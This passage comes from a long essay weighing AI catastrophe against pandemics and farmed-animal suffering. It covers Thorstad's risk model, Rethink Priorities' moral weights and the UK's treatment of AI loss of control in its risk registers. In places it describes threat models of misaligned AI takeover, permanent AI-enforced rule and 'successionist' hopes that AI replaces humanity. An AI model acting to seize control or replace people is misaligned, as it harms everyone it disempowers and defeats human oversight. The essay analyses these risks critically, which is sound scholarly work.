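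*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that a machine without a metabolism could only imitate a conscious being. The argument relies on idealism, roughly the view that mind is more fundamental than matter, so it will not persuade people who reject that view. Shiller takes conscious machines for granted but sketches a reason to expect them. If artificial parts can do everything that brain cells do, a machine made of such parts could behave just as people do, and its behaviour would be some evidence that it felt as they do. Behaviour is weaker evidence when developers have trained a system to seem sympathetic, because the system might seem just as alive if it felt nothing.

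#### Replacement as a wrong

A violent takeover would wrong the people it killed even if their successors lived wonderful lives. If a burglar murdered a family and gave their house to a happier one, the second family's happiness would not excuse the murder. On a person-affecting view, it would not even count as compensation, because the first family gained nothing from it.

Utilitarians who count all future happiness have the strongest reason to fear extinction by a virus. But they have less reason to be sure that replacement by AI would be a disaster, because that depends on how much happiness the AI successors would have. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive has a simpler case against a violent AI takeover, since it would kill those people or take away their freedom.

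Replacement might also be worse than an empty planet. If a virus killed every human, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or one might already exist elsewhere. An AI system that spread through space in pursuit of a worthless goal could use up the room and materials that other species would have needed.

AI systems may also deserve moral consideration before any catastrophe. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems whose interests matter. These aims may conflict, because confining a conscious system or rewriting its goals might harm it, whereas doctors could eradicate smallpox without considering the virus's interests.

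Some people would welcome AI as humanity's successor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that such "successionist" ideas have gained momentum in recent years, and mentions a 2015 attempt to found a religion devoted to an AI god. It warns that such an ideology might persuade people to let AI choose humanity's goals. This route to catastrophe is nearly unique to AI, since hardly anyone wants a pathogen to replace humanity.

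### Survival under permanent bad rule

During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under communist rule or die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this comparison ignored people in other countries and future generations. Once future generations count, extinction is a much greater loss than a bad government that people eventually overthrow, but the comparison is harder if nobody can ever overthrow it.

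Human tyrants grow old and, like companies, depend on people who may desert them. AI could do those people's work, and an AI that ruled in its own right would not have to die. A pandemic might help a tyrant seize power, but a virus cannot govern. AI might therefore make permanent bad rule possible for the first time, or at least much more likely, though such rule would not be a new kind of loss.

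Even a system designed to protect people could cause such a loss. If its only aim was to preserve the human species, it might keep everyone unconscious in sealed containers. Humanity would survive, but few people would think this much better than extinction.

Other outcomes could be worse than extinction. Pain guides animals away from injury, and an AI indifferent to suffering might give its worker programs something like pain if that made them work better. It could run enormous numbers of these programs. Nobody knows whether software can suffer. Programs that suffer might be rare if suffering requires a complicated sense of self, but if simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would be more likely to create them by accident.

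Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, extinction 0 and permanent mass suffering −50. Compared with flourishing, extinction loses 100 and suffering loses 150, so removing a 1% chance of suffering would be worth one and a half times as much as removing a 1% chance of extinction. The numbers are invented, but as long as permanent mass suffering ranks below extinction, someone who counts only deaths would miss the worst outcome.

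The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because the future could still fall far short of what is possible. He calls human extinction and misaligned AI takeover "roughly zero-value futures". In MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, the expected value of the future is approximately

Surviving × Flourishing

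Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. For example, if humanity has a 75% chance of surviving and can then expect 20% of the best possible value, the overall expected value is 15%. Removing all the risk would raise this to 20%, but doubling Flourishing to 40% would raise it to 30%.

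MacAskill and Trammell conclude that the two aims have comparable priority. Their conclusion depends on how far a typical future would fall short of its possible value, which nobody can measure. In an article for Forethought, the research organisation that published the essays, MacAskill says survival would probably bring only a small fraction of that value. Even without an AI takeover, the future might be disappointing because a few people controlled the AI, or because animal farming continued on a vast scale.

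The formula is less useful for comparing catastrophes, because it gives all of them a value of roughly zero. That is reasonable for a virus that kills everyone, but for AI it leaves out the possibility that a successor might have positive value, and the possibility that permanent suffering might have a value far below zero.

### How much of the future does prevention save?

Parfit's argument for the importance of preventing extinction is much weaker if humanity would soon die out anyway. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, makes this point with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century brings the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

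v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing any later risk. This raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. If humanity survives, it gains this century, worth v, and then faces the same future as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these are worth v/r, so the gain from cutting the risk is

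fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk gains half a century on average, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only one century on average.

A century of life for all humanity is still an enormous benefit. Thorstad disputes the stronger claim that reducing existential risk is so valuable that almost nothing else compares. In this model, cutting the risk by one trillionth is worth one trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. The gain is larger if later centuries are better than this one, but it is still modest when risk is high. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries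 passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 times the present century. People who think risk will stay high therefore have less reason to make large sacrifices for the distant future.

The model also assumes that nothing of value follows a catastrophe, which may not be true of an AI catastrophe. Suppose every catastrophe left behind AI successors whose future was worth the same whenever it began. The gain would still be fv, because at a constant risk a catastrophe would eventually happen and the successors would take over anyway. What an AI catastrophe leaves behind matters only if people can avoid catastrophe for good, or if the alternative is a catastrophe with a different aftermath.

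#### Could safe AI end the danger?

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk may be high now but fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for the phase when a civilisation has powerful technology but has not learned to control it. The table shows how many centuries of value people would gain by cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20% a century during that phase.

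| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **0.1%** | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| **0.01%** | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The gain from reducing the risk now is large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Someone with a 20% daily chance of dying has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive if the danger ends after this weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do.

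Thorstad doubts most of the reasons for expecting the risk to fall so sharply. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by that much. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but he thinks new technology drives the largest risks more than consumption does, and safety technology can be dangerous too. Colonies on other planets would help after an asteroid strike, but a few settlers on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth. In an earlier version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad concluded that the arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak.

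He left the argument from AI open. A safe and highly capable system might detect engineered pathogens, prevent wars and stop anyone from building dangerous AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found five speakers who claimed that superintelligent AI would solve existential threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Bostrom has suggested that AI might do this by putting civilisation under a single entity's control.

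If this could work, the benefits would be much larger than in the simple model. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. If safe AI lowered the risk to 0.1% from the next century onwards, the future would be worth 800 centuries. Raising the chance of that reduction by one percentage point would therefore add about eight centuries, while halving this century's risk in the simple model adds only half a century.

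AI differs from hazards such as viruses because a safe version might help prevent other catastrophes, including nuclear war. But this does not make an AI catastrophe a greater loss than extinction by other means. If safe AI is going to end the danger, a pandemic that kills everyone before then would destroy the same long future, so preventing the pandemic becomes more valuable too.

The argument makes strong assumptions. Developers would have to build such a system within a few centuries, and it would have to keep almost every risk low, including the risk from its own mistakes and from rival systems. At a risk of 0.1% a century, humanity would survive for about 100,000 years on average. Even at 0.01%, it would survive for only about a million years on average and would have virtually no chance of lasting the billion years Parfit had in mind.

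One reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought that figure absurdly pessimistic. The reader argued that engineers routinely make complicated machines far more reliable, and that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to destroy than an aeroplane. But engineers made aeroplanes safer partly by learning from crashes, and as Bostrom noted, humanity could not learn from its own extinction.

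The system would also need enough power to stop every government, company and individual from causing a catastrophe. Anyone who controlled it could use the same power to prevent a revolution. If its goals were bad, or its controllers were tyrants, it might keep humanity alive for a million years under a government that nobody could remove.

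## How does AI risk compare with farmed-animal suffering?

If farmed animals can feel pleasure and pain, many of them are certainly suffering now, whereas AI may never cause human extinction. Donors with limited money still have to choose between the two problems, and some researchers have tried to measure both on one scale. If they can, AI risk is less exceptional than it may seem, because people can weigh it even against an ongoing harm to other species.

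### How many animals do people farm?

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens. The total rose by about 1.85% in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. These figures come from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that the FAO's total for 2022, 83 billion, leaves out the male chicks that egg producers kill.

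Fish are harder to count because the FAO publishes their weight, not their number. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, combined those weights with the typical size of each species at slaughter. They estimated that farmers killed 124 billion finfish (range 78 to 171 billion) in 2019, nine times as many as in 1990. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* gives 130 billion for 2022. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* also cites a much lower midpoint of 77 billion for 2019. Including shrimp would change the total far more than settling that disagreement. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* cites an estimate that people kill between 7.6 and 76 trillion farmed and wild shrimp and prawns a year.

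The number of animals alive at one time is a better measure of suffering than the number slaughtered in a year, because a chicken that dies young has less time to suffer. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, estimates that farms hold 31 billion land animals and between 39 and 216 billion fish at any moment. *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (Our World in Data, 2023) estimates that about 74% of the land animals, or 23 billion, and nearly all the fish are on factory farms. The term "factory farm" has no single definition. US regulators look for farms that confine many animals for at least 45 days a year, but do not measure the space each animal has. The global share is also uncertain because it relies partly on older figures whose method is unclear.

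### Counting deaths and counting years

The simplest comparison counts deaths. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI. If any such catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, these risks would amount to about 2.7 million and 8 million expected deaths a year. Both totals are somewhat too high, because Ord's estimates include catastrophes that people survive.

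Including animals in the comparison requires moral weights, which are estimates of how much one individual's welfare counts relative to another's. Suppose a land animal counts for a tenth of a human and a fish for a hundredth. The farmed animals slaughtered in a year then count for as much as about 10 billion humans. This is almost 3,800 times the expected deaths from engineered pandemics and about 1,260 times those from AI. Some people conclude from such calculations that farmed-animal suffering is at least 100 times as large as the expected harm from engineered pandemics. That lower figure seems to leave a wide margin for error.

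But the sum counts a chicken's death as a tenth of a person's death. Most factory-farmed chickens die within two months of hatching, whereas a person killed in a catastrophe might lose 40 years of life. The main harm to the chicken is also its suffering while alive, not the years it lost. A better comparison would be between the time animals spend suffering and the years of life people would lose.

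Factory farms hold 23 billion land animals at any given time. If each animal counts for a tenth of a human and its life is, on average, halfway between neutral and the worst it could have, their suffering each year is as bad as the loss of 1.15 billion years of healthy human life. If each human death loses 40 years of life, the expected annual loss is 107 million years from engineered pandemics and 320 million from AI. Farming still causes the greater harm, about 11 times that of pandemics and 3.6 times that of AI. These margins are now small enough that different inputs could reverse the result.

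### How much does a chicken count?

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* is the most detailed attempt to estimate moral weights. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst it can feel at any one time. Nobody can measure this directly, so the researchers reviewed the evidence on more than 90 traits across 11 farmed species, looking for signs of complex decisions, emotions and mental representations. They combined the results in several models and adjusted them for the chance that each species is sentient and for how quickly it may experience time.

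The table shows their estimates, on a scale where a human has a range of 1.

| Species | Median estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| **Pigs** | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| **Chickens** | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| **Carp** | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| **Salmon** | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| **Shrimp** | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

A range of 0.332 compares how intense a chicken's feelings and a person's can be at a given moment. It does not mean that one person is worth three chickens, because their lives also differ in length. If a chicken dies at two months and a person at 80 years, the person has about 1,450 times the chicken's total capacity for welfare.

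Welfare ranges are more useful for estimating how much good a reform would do. Rethink Priorities gives the example of hens with a welfare range of 0.1. In the example, caged hens are half as badly off as a hen can be, and hens in a cage-free barn are a quarter as badly off. Moving one hen from a cage to a barn for a year is then worth a quarter of 0.1, or 0.025, years of healthy human life, so moving 40 hens would do as much good as giving one person an extra healthy year.

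These estimates assume hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. The researchers think that rejecting it might lower the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not much more. The estimates also assume that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them. Someone who thinks human pain matters more than equally intense animal pain could apply a further discount, and no experiment could show how large it should be.

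Neuron counts would give much lower weights. A chicken has 0.2% to 0.5% as many neurons as a human, according to *How much current animal suffering does longtermism let us ignore?*. Rethink Priorities doubts that neuron counts are a good guide on their own. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* argues that the project favoured animals at four points. A reply asks for a positive reason to think that chickens feel pain much less intensely than people do. The request is fair, but the lack of such a reason does not establish the median estimate, and Rethink Priorities calls its numbers placeholders.

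The high estimate of a chicken's moral weight is more than 400 times the low one, while Ord's figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100. Although chickens can be studied now, people who distrust AI forecasts for relying on judgement have at least as much reason to distrust a precise moral weight for a chicken.

### What changes the ranking?

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the calculation above, starting from a weight of 0.1 for land animals and an AI risk of 10% a century. Harms are in millions of years of healthy human life, or the equivalent, per year.

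| Change | Farmed animals | AI extinction | Larger harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1,150 | 320 | Farming, 3.6 times |
| **Land animals have a weight of 0.332** | 3,800 | 320 | Farming, 12 times |
| **Land animals have a weight of 0.002** | 23 | 320 | AI, 14 times |
| **111 billion fish count, at 0.01 each** | 1,700 | 320 | Farming, 5 times |
| **AI risk is 0.38% a century** | 1,150 | 12 | Farming, 95 times |
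| **Two future generations of people count** | 1,150 | 1,600 | AI, 1.4 times |

AI is the larger problem if a chicken is given the lowest weight, even without counting anyone unborn, but farming is far larger under the superforecasters' estimate and the other starting assumptions. If future generations count in full, two more generations of 8 billion people, each living 80 years, are enough to make AI the larger problem under the original assumptions, and a longer future would soon outweigh every other number in the table.

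Giving future people very little weight may not change this. If each future person counted for a thousandth of a person alive today, but there were a million times as many of them, they would together count for 1,000 times as much as everyone alive. Anyone who ranks farmed-animal suffering first therefore needs either a reason to give future people almost no weight, such as the person-affecting view, or a reason to doubt that the future will be so long or so good.

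The table also measures only the size of each problem. A donor needs to know how much of each problem an extra dollar would remove, and a smaller problem may be easier to reduce.

### Should certain harm count for more?

Most people would hesitate to maximise expected value in every case. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* describes a choice between a 99% chance of saving ten people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The gamble would save 12 people on average and the safer option 9.9, but many people would choose the safer option because the gamble would almost certainly save nobody.

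The study distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion. People may dislike spending money on something that makes no difference or does harm. They may want above all to prevent the worst states of the world. Or they may be wary of acting on very uncertain probabilities, which decision theorists call ambiguity aversion.

Someone who wants to make a difference has more reason to help hens than to work on existential risk. Campaigns to persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens have worked before, while a project to prevent extinction will probably change nothing and may make a catastrophe more likely. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes could favour either cause, because extinction is one of those outcomes, but so is a world in which billions of hens suffer intensely, and we may already live in that world.

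To see how much these attitudes matter, Rethink Priorities modelled how much good $1,000 would do in several projects. The scores below are powers of ten, so a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good and a score of −3 means more than 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column. "Long" means the effects of an existential-risk project last 10,000 to 100,000 years, and "short" means they last 100 to 1,000 years. A bold project has larger expected effects than a cautious one, but is more likely to fail or backfire.

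| Project | Expected value alone | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk, bold, long** | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| **Existential risk, cautious, long** | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Existential risk, bold, short** | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| **Existential risk, cautious, short** | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Cage-free campaigns for hens** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
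| **Cleaner water for farmed shrimp** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Malaria nets** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bold existential-risk project with long effects has the highest expected value on the list, but for a donor who is averse to making no difference, it ranks last and counts as doing more harm than good. This kind of result does not require extreme aversion. A donor who cares only about expected value would choose a chance of saving 1,000 people over saving ten for certain if that chance was above 1%. In the model, a donor who would insist on at least 3% should not give to any of the existential-risk projects.

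The hen campaigns did well under nearly every attitude to risk and failed only in one model, at the highest level of risk aversion the researchers tested. But their lead over malaria nets depends on moral weights. If sentient hens have a welfare range of 0.01 to 0.04, the campaigns would probably still do more good than nets, but less than ten times as much. The shrimp project is hypothetical, and the researchers guessed its cost and chance of success from a different project.

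The results for existential risk are also tentative, since they rest on a simplified model and many guesses about how well projects work. They apply to small donations at one time, not to what governments or all donors together should do. They are not specific to AI either. A donor who dislikes making no difference would rate a bold project to prevent an engineered pandemic as poorly as an AI project with the same chances of working and of backfiring.

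### Duties that sums leave out

Adding up harms ignores who causes them. Many people think the duty not to hurt others is stronger than the duty to protect them from danger. Someone who buys eggs from caged hens pays for the hens' confinement, but has no similar part in creating dangerous AI. That person may have a duty to stop buying the eggs even if AI is the larger problem. Avoiding eggs also costs little, and the person can still give all their money to AI safety.

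The same duty may apply to AI developers. If they knowingly expose everyone to a serious risk of death without permission, they do more than fail to prevent harm. The same would be true of a laboratory that made a deadly virus without proper precautions. The distinction between inflicting harm and allowing it therefore separates egg buyers from bystanders and developers from the people they endanger, but not AI from other hazards that people create.

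Some moral theories don't add up benefits across individuals. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* considers one of them, contractualism, under which a principle is acceptable only if no one could reasonably object to it. Contractualists usually compare people's complaints one by one. A child who will die without a malaria net has a strong complaint. Suppose a safety project would lower everyone's risk of death by one in ten million. It would save 800 lives on average, but if a donor funds nets instead, no single person has much of a complaint. Contractualists disagree about whether hens can have such complaints, so the theory may rank both existential risk and farmed animals below global health.

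*How much current animal suffering does longtermism let us ignore?* uses a thought experiment to test whether people have good reasons for setting animals aside. Its author, a board member of the animal charity The Humane League, asks readers whether they would still put the long-term future first if millions of people were spending their adult lives in cages. That number comes from counting each hen as a thousandth of a human. Anyone who would put the caged people first needs to explain why billions of hens do not matter as much. The author suspects that many of the explanations come from habit and self-interest, since people like cheap meat.

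One longtermist replied that the imaginary case is close to the real one. By one estimate, about 25 million people live in slavery, and longtermists already work on other problems because they think they can do more good there, not because they think slavery is acceptable. The reply shows that a longtermist can neglect caged hens without despising animals, but not that working on the future does more good, which depends on the same uncertain numbers as before.

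### Will AI make other causes pointless?

The two problems may be connected, because AI could change animal farming. Some people argue that this makes work on farmed animals pointless, because advanced AI will either go well and invent something better than factory farming or go badly and leave no humans to farm animals. A milder argument is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that campaigners should save their money until the world is more stable.

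An invention alone may not end factory farming. AI might find a way to grow meat from cells at a fraction of today's price, but companies would still have to build the factories, regulators would have to approve the product, and customers would have to want it. Many people have been slow to accept existing substitutes. Meat companies could also use AI to lobby, advertise, and raise more animals at lower cost. No comparable industry benefits from malaria, so AI may do more to reduce malaria than to reduce the suffering of farmed animals.

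An AI system that did what people wanted would not necessarily oppose factory farming, since most people buy its products. It could make farming more efficient without making it kinder. But if AI made people much richer, they might pay for better conditions, and very cheap cultured meat could change habits quickly once it was in the shops. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Even if AI ended factory farming in ten years, a campaign that improved hens' lives next year would spare them much of the suffering in between.

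The possibility that an AI disaster would make animal campaigns irrelevant does not show that everyone should work on AI risk. A nuclear war could also make them irrelevant, but few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing one. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century human life would be extinct, civilisation would be in ruins or the world would be under a single government. None of these happened, and work on other problems in the meantime was worth doing.

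Rethink Priorities quantifies this reply in the model behind its Cross-Cause Fund, which it launched in 2026 to divide donations between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. If a donor thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the near future, the model cuts the value of every project outside AI safety, including work on hen welfare, by 10%. A donor would have to dismiss other causes on this ground only if they were nearly certain of such a catastrophe.

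This does not show that those causes deserve as much money as AI. A project can keep 90% of its value and still do less good than another, and one reader of Rethink Priorities' work objected that this had always been the stronger case for AI. The fund's model can represent that view. In a worked example from Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass*, a donor is neutral about risk, cares about people in the far future and gives animals no weight, but the fund that ranks highest works on biosecurity, not AI.

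Rethink Priorities recommends dividing the money among causes. Its researchers think that giving everything to one cause would require too much confidence in one set of moral weights and attitudes to risk, and that each extra dollar given to the same cause does less good. The Cross-Cause Fund gave out more than $700,000 across all three areas in its first round, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*.

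One critic complained that half the research team had been strong advocates for animals and that none seemed to specialise in global health. The organisation disputed this description of its team and asked the critic to identify specific errors in its published assumptions. The critic, who also thought animals should get far more money, answered that a model with hundreds of subjective choices can be biased even if no single choice is an error. That is a good reason to run the model with other people's inputs, which donors can do.

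### Could survival make things worse for animals?

Preventing human extinction would also keep animal farming going, at least for a while. Suppose Rethink Priorities' median weights are right, every farmed land animal counts as a chicken and every farmed fish as a carp, and all of those on factory farms are halfway to their worst possible life. Their suffering each year would then be equivalent to 8.8 billion human years, slightly more than the 8 billion that people live in that time. On those assumptions, today's world contains more bad than good.

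The result depends heavily on the weights used. With the lower weights of the original calculation, the animals' suffering comes to only 1.7 billion years. Even if the higher figure is right, ending factory farming would be the better response, because it would remove the suffering and keep the human lives. But the calculation challenges the assumption that human survival is good regardless of what people do. If animals' welfare is part of the value of the future, making factory farming permanent on a vast scale could meet Greaves's definition of an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

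Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, has argued that widening people's moral concern should take priority over reducing the risk of extinction. Like MacAskill, he is concerned with the quality of the future, which depends on whose interests the people or machines in charge take into account. Most sentient beings in the future may not be human. If AI locks in today's values, beings that nobody cares about now might suffer for as long as civilisation lasts. Anthis therefore thinks advocates should try to widen concern while values can still change.

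In a passage in the discussion of *How much current animal suffering does longtermism let us ignore?*, Anthis says he is "not particularly concerned about the factory farming of biological animals" continuing into the far future. His longer-term worry is about artificial minds, such as the suffering worker programs described earlier. On this view, campaigns for farmed animals would help mainly by getting people used to caring about beings unlike themselves.

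The same discussion questions whether the future will be full of animals. People might one day live as software, with no need for meat and no wish to keep biological animals, so spreading into space would not spread factory farming. This is a good objection to simply multiplying today's farms by the number of habitable planets, but it does not weaken Anthis's argument, because a digital civilisation could still mistreat digital minds.

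A more damaging objection is that work chosen for its effect on the far future would probably differ from work chosen to help animals now. Cage-free campaigns are very unlikely to be the best way to do both, and nobody has shown that concern for hens leads to concern for software. Someone persuaded by Anthis might do better to seek legal protection for any sentient being, or to study which machines could suffer.

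The order of the two tasks, widening moral concern and making AI controllable, is also open to dispute. Extinction is final, but survivors can widen their concern later, as people did when one country after another abolished slavery. Anthis's case for widening concern first therefore needs the extra premise that values will soon become fixed. A misaligned AI that took control would treat animals and digital minds according to its own goals, so AI may have to be made controllable before wider human concern can have any effect. But if developers succeed and the people in control care only about humans, animals may gain nothing, so wider concern would still be needed.

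### One moral category or two?

People who prioritize AI risk and people who prioritize farmed animals can use the same formula. They may disagree about how much a hen feels, how likely an AI catastrophe is, or how much future people count, and changing any one of those inputs can reverse the ranking. Their disagreement is within one moral category, like a dispute over whether to spend money on cancer or road safety, although the inputs are much harder to check.

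People who reject the formula do not put AI in a category of its own either. A duty not to inflict harm applies to farmers, careless virologists and AI developers. Reluctance to risk making no difference counts against any effort that is unlikely to succeed. A wish to help identifiable victims favours hens and children with malaria over the possible victims of a pandemic as much as over those of AI. If there is a moral distinction here, it is between present and possible harm, and AI belongs in the second group with engineered pathogens and nuclear war.

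AI does differ from those hazards in its effect on animals. A virus that killed every human would end factory farming but would not shape what came next. AI could end factory farming while people survived, make it cheaper and larger, or create new kinds of beings for people to exploit. Anyone who cares about animals therefore has a reason to care how AI develops, even if they put the chance of human extinction close to zero.

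## How do official and company frameworks class AI risk?

Emergency planners need a list of things to plan for before philosophers agree on what kind of danger AI is. Someone has to decide whether to list AI as a hazard, list it as something that makes other hazards worse, or leave it out. Whether to consider human extinction is a separate decision, and few of the lists in use mention extinction.

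### The UK's two lists

The UK government publishes a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, for emergency planners, businesses and charities. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. Its companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, including heatwaves, terrorist attacks and the loss of satellite services.

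For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK Government defines as the worst plausible version of the risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Panels from industry, universities, charities and local bodies challenge the scenarios. Each scenario then gets two scores from 1 to 5.

The likelihood score is 1 for a chance below 0.2%, 2 for 0.2 to 1%, 3 for 1 to 5%, 4 for 5 to 25%, and 5 for anything higher. The chance is measured over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two for malicious acts because attackers change their methods quickly. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and the loss of essential services. The most severe consequences determine this score.

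The pandemic scenario involves "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by a pathogen not yet identified. Officials assume that up to half the population falls ill. They give the scenario 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which puts it among the most serious risks in the register. A failure of the drinking water supply also scores 5 for impact in the 2026 edition. Because 5 is the highest score, human extinction would get the same impact score as a water failure.

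Extinction is unlikely to be scored in the register, because a reasonable worst case leaves out extremes such as a pandemic that kills everyone. The method excludes the worst outcomes of both AI and disease, so the absence of extinction from the register does not show that officials think AI is less dangerous than disease.

The register scores acute risks, which are discrete emergencies such as a flood or pandemic, whereas the government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The government also lists climate change and antimicrobial resistance, the growing ability of microbes to survive drugs, as chronic risks. When an MP asked about climate tipping points, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the register covers discrete events likely within two to five years, according to *Climate Change* (2025) on Parallel Parliament,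 a website that republishes parliamentary answers.

The UK government published its first separate study of chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. It covers 26 risks under seven themes and gives none of them a likelihood score. Officials explain that the usual probability-based methods work less well for systemic, lasting problems. Instead, they reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how each risk might affect the others.

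The entry on AI focuses on frontier systems, meaning highly capable models that can do a wide range of tasks. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses, rising energy use, and "data poisoning", which means corrupting a model by tampering with its training data. Under longer-term uncertainties, officials discuss unemployment and an AI arms race between countries. They warn that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but do not discuss extinction or AI systems escaping human control.

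The entry also maps links to other risks, showing AI as a risk amplifier. AI could help criminals commit fraud on a larger scale, hackers carry out more sophisticated attacks, or someone design a biological weapon. In that last case, the acute risk is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, which the register already lists.

A risk classed as chronic can still cause emergencies. The UK Government says that climate change makes severe weather more likely and that antimicrobial resistance worsens outbreaks of disease. The register covers these sudden effects with entries for floods, heatwaves and outbreaks. It also has entries that cover AI's effects on hacking and weapons, but in those emergencies people use AI to attack other people. The guide to the 2026 edition describes no emergency in which an AI system is out of control.

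### Loss of control in the UK's registers

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, when the government described its risks as "spanning chronic and acute" and gave misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness as examples, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and asked for a committee of ministers to track it.

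In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis replied that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the government keeps every entry under review, but he did not say whether the scenarios would be included (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He added that a different document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's AI Risk Register, does include them.

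So officials had identified the danger but put it in a register about AI instead of the one that emergency planners across the country use. Jarvis did not describe the scenarios or say whether any ends in extinction.

The same MP asked the science department how the government coordinates preparations for a loss of control. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply that Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, gave on 5 March. Narayan said many experts take the possibility seriously. He pointed to research at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and to a fund of up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. Both are ways to prevent a loss of control, and he did not name any mechanism for coordinating departments if one happened.

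The science department has since closed, and its responsibilities went to two other departments and the Cabinet Office, according to the UK Government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page. The page does not say which of the three now keeps the AI Risk Register.

#### The July 2026 edition

Jones was the minister who presented the 2026 edition. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, he said AI offered large economic opportunities but also gave criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks. The Cabinet Office announced seven new risks, including interference in elections and cyber attacks on water systems, data infrastructure and the police. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties.

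The guide also says the government is monitoring how AI affects the risks already in the register. Its only worked example is again a cyber attack, which AI can make faster and easier for beginners. The officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, could contribute to it or make it worse. AI therefore influences the scores of many risks, though it has no score of its own. For instance, an official assessing the risk of a biological attack would have to consider whether AI helps the attacker.

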